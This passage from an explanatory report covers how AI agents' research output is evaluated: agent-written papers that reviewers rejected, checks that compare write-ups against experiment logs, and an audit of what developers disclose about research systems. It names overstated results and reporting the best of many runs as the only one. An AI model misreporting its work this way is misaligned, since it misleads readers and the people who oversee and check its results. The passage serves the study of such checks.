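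In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which evaluated whole research papers written by agents. The agents worked on two questions whose answers were still unpublished, so they could not look them up. They did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both. A second model, running in different agent software, failed in the same ways.

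Two questions are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge an answer harshly if it took another route. But they are also the most likely to notice a claim that the experiments don't justify. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the team recorded its predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to claim afterwards that the outcome was obvious.

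A checker can catch overstated results by comparing the write-up with the experiment's log. A program compares every number in the write-up with the recorded output, and a person or a separate model reads the log without seeing the write-up and states what the experiment showed. If that account differs from the write-up, the checker should go by the log. The system should also list every run, because reporting the best of 30 runs as though it were the only one misleads readers even when each number is correct.

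### What developers disclose

Outsiders can make these checks only if developers release the material needed for them. In August 2026, Ding and colleagues published an audit of 24 research systems, mostly in computing and AI, chosen from 125 candidates. Developers released code for 83% of the systems, but released the seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%, and reported a novelty check for only 38%.

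These rates cover only what teams reported, and a team may have searched carefully for earlier work without mentioning it. The novelty figure is also less reliable than the one for code, because two raters agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files.

Nine of the systems ran a closed loop, in which results lead to further experiments without a person in between. Ding and colleagues classed seven of these loops as mechanical re-runs and an eighth as self-reported with no external check. The only system with an externally validated check inside its loop was built before LLM agents existed.

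Code lets another laboratory run the system again, but models give different answers each time. A new run also can't show how many attempts came before the published one, whereas traces can. For ShadowMiner, Choi published the settings, the failed experiments and the correction from 40 matches to 39, but not the code or the data, so an outside specialist cannot check the 22 disputed pairs and decide which judge was right.
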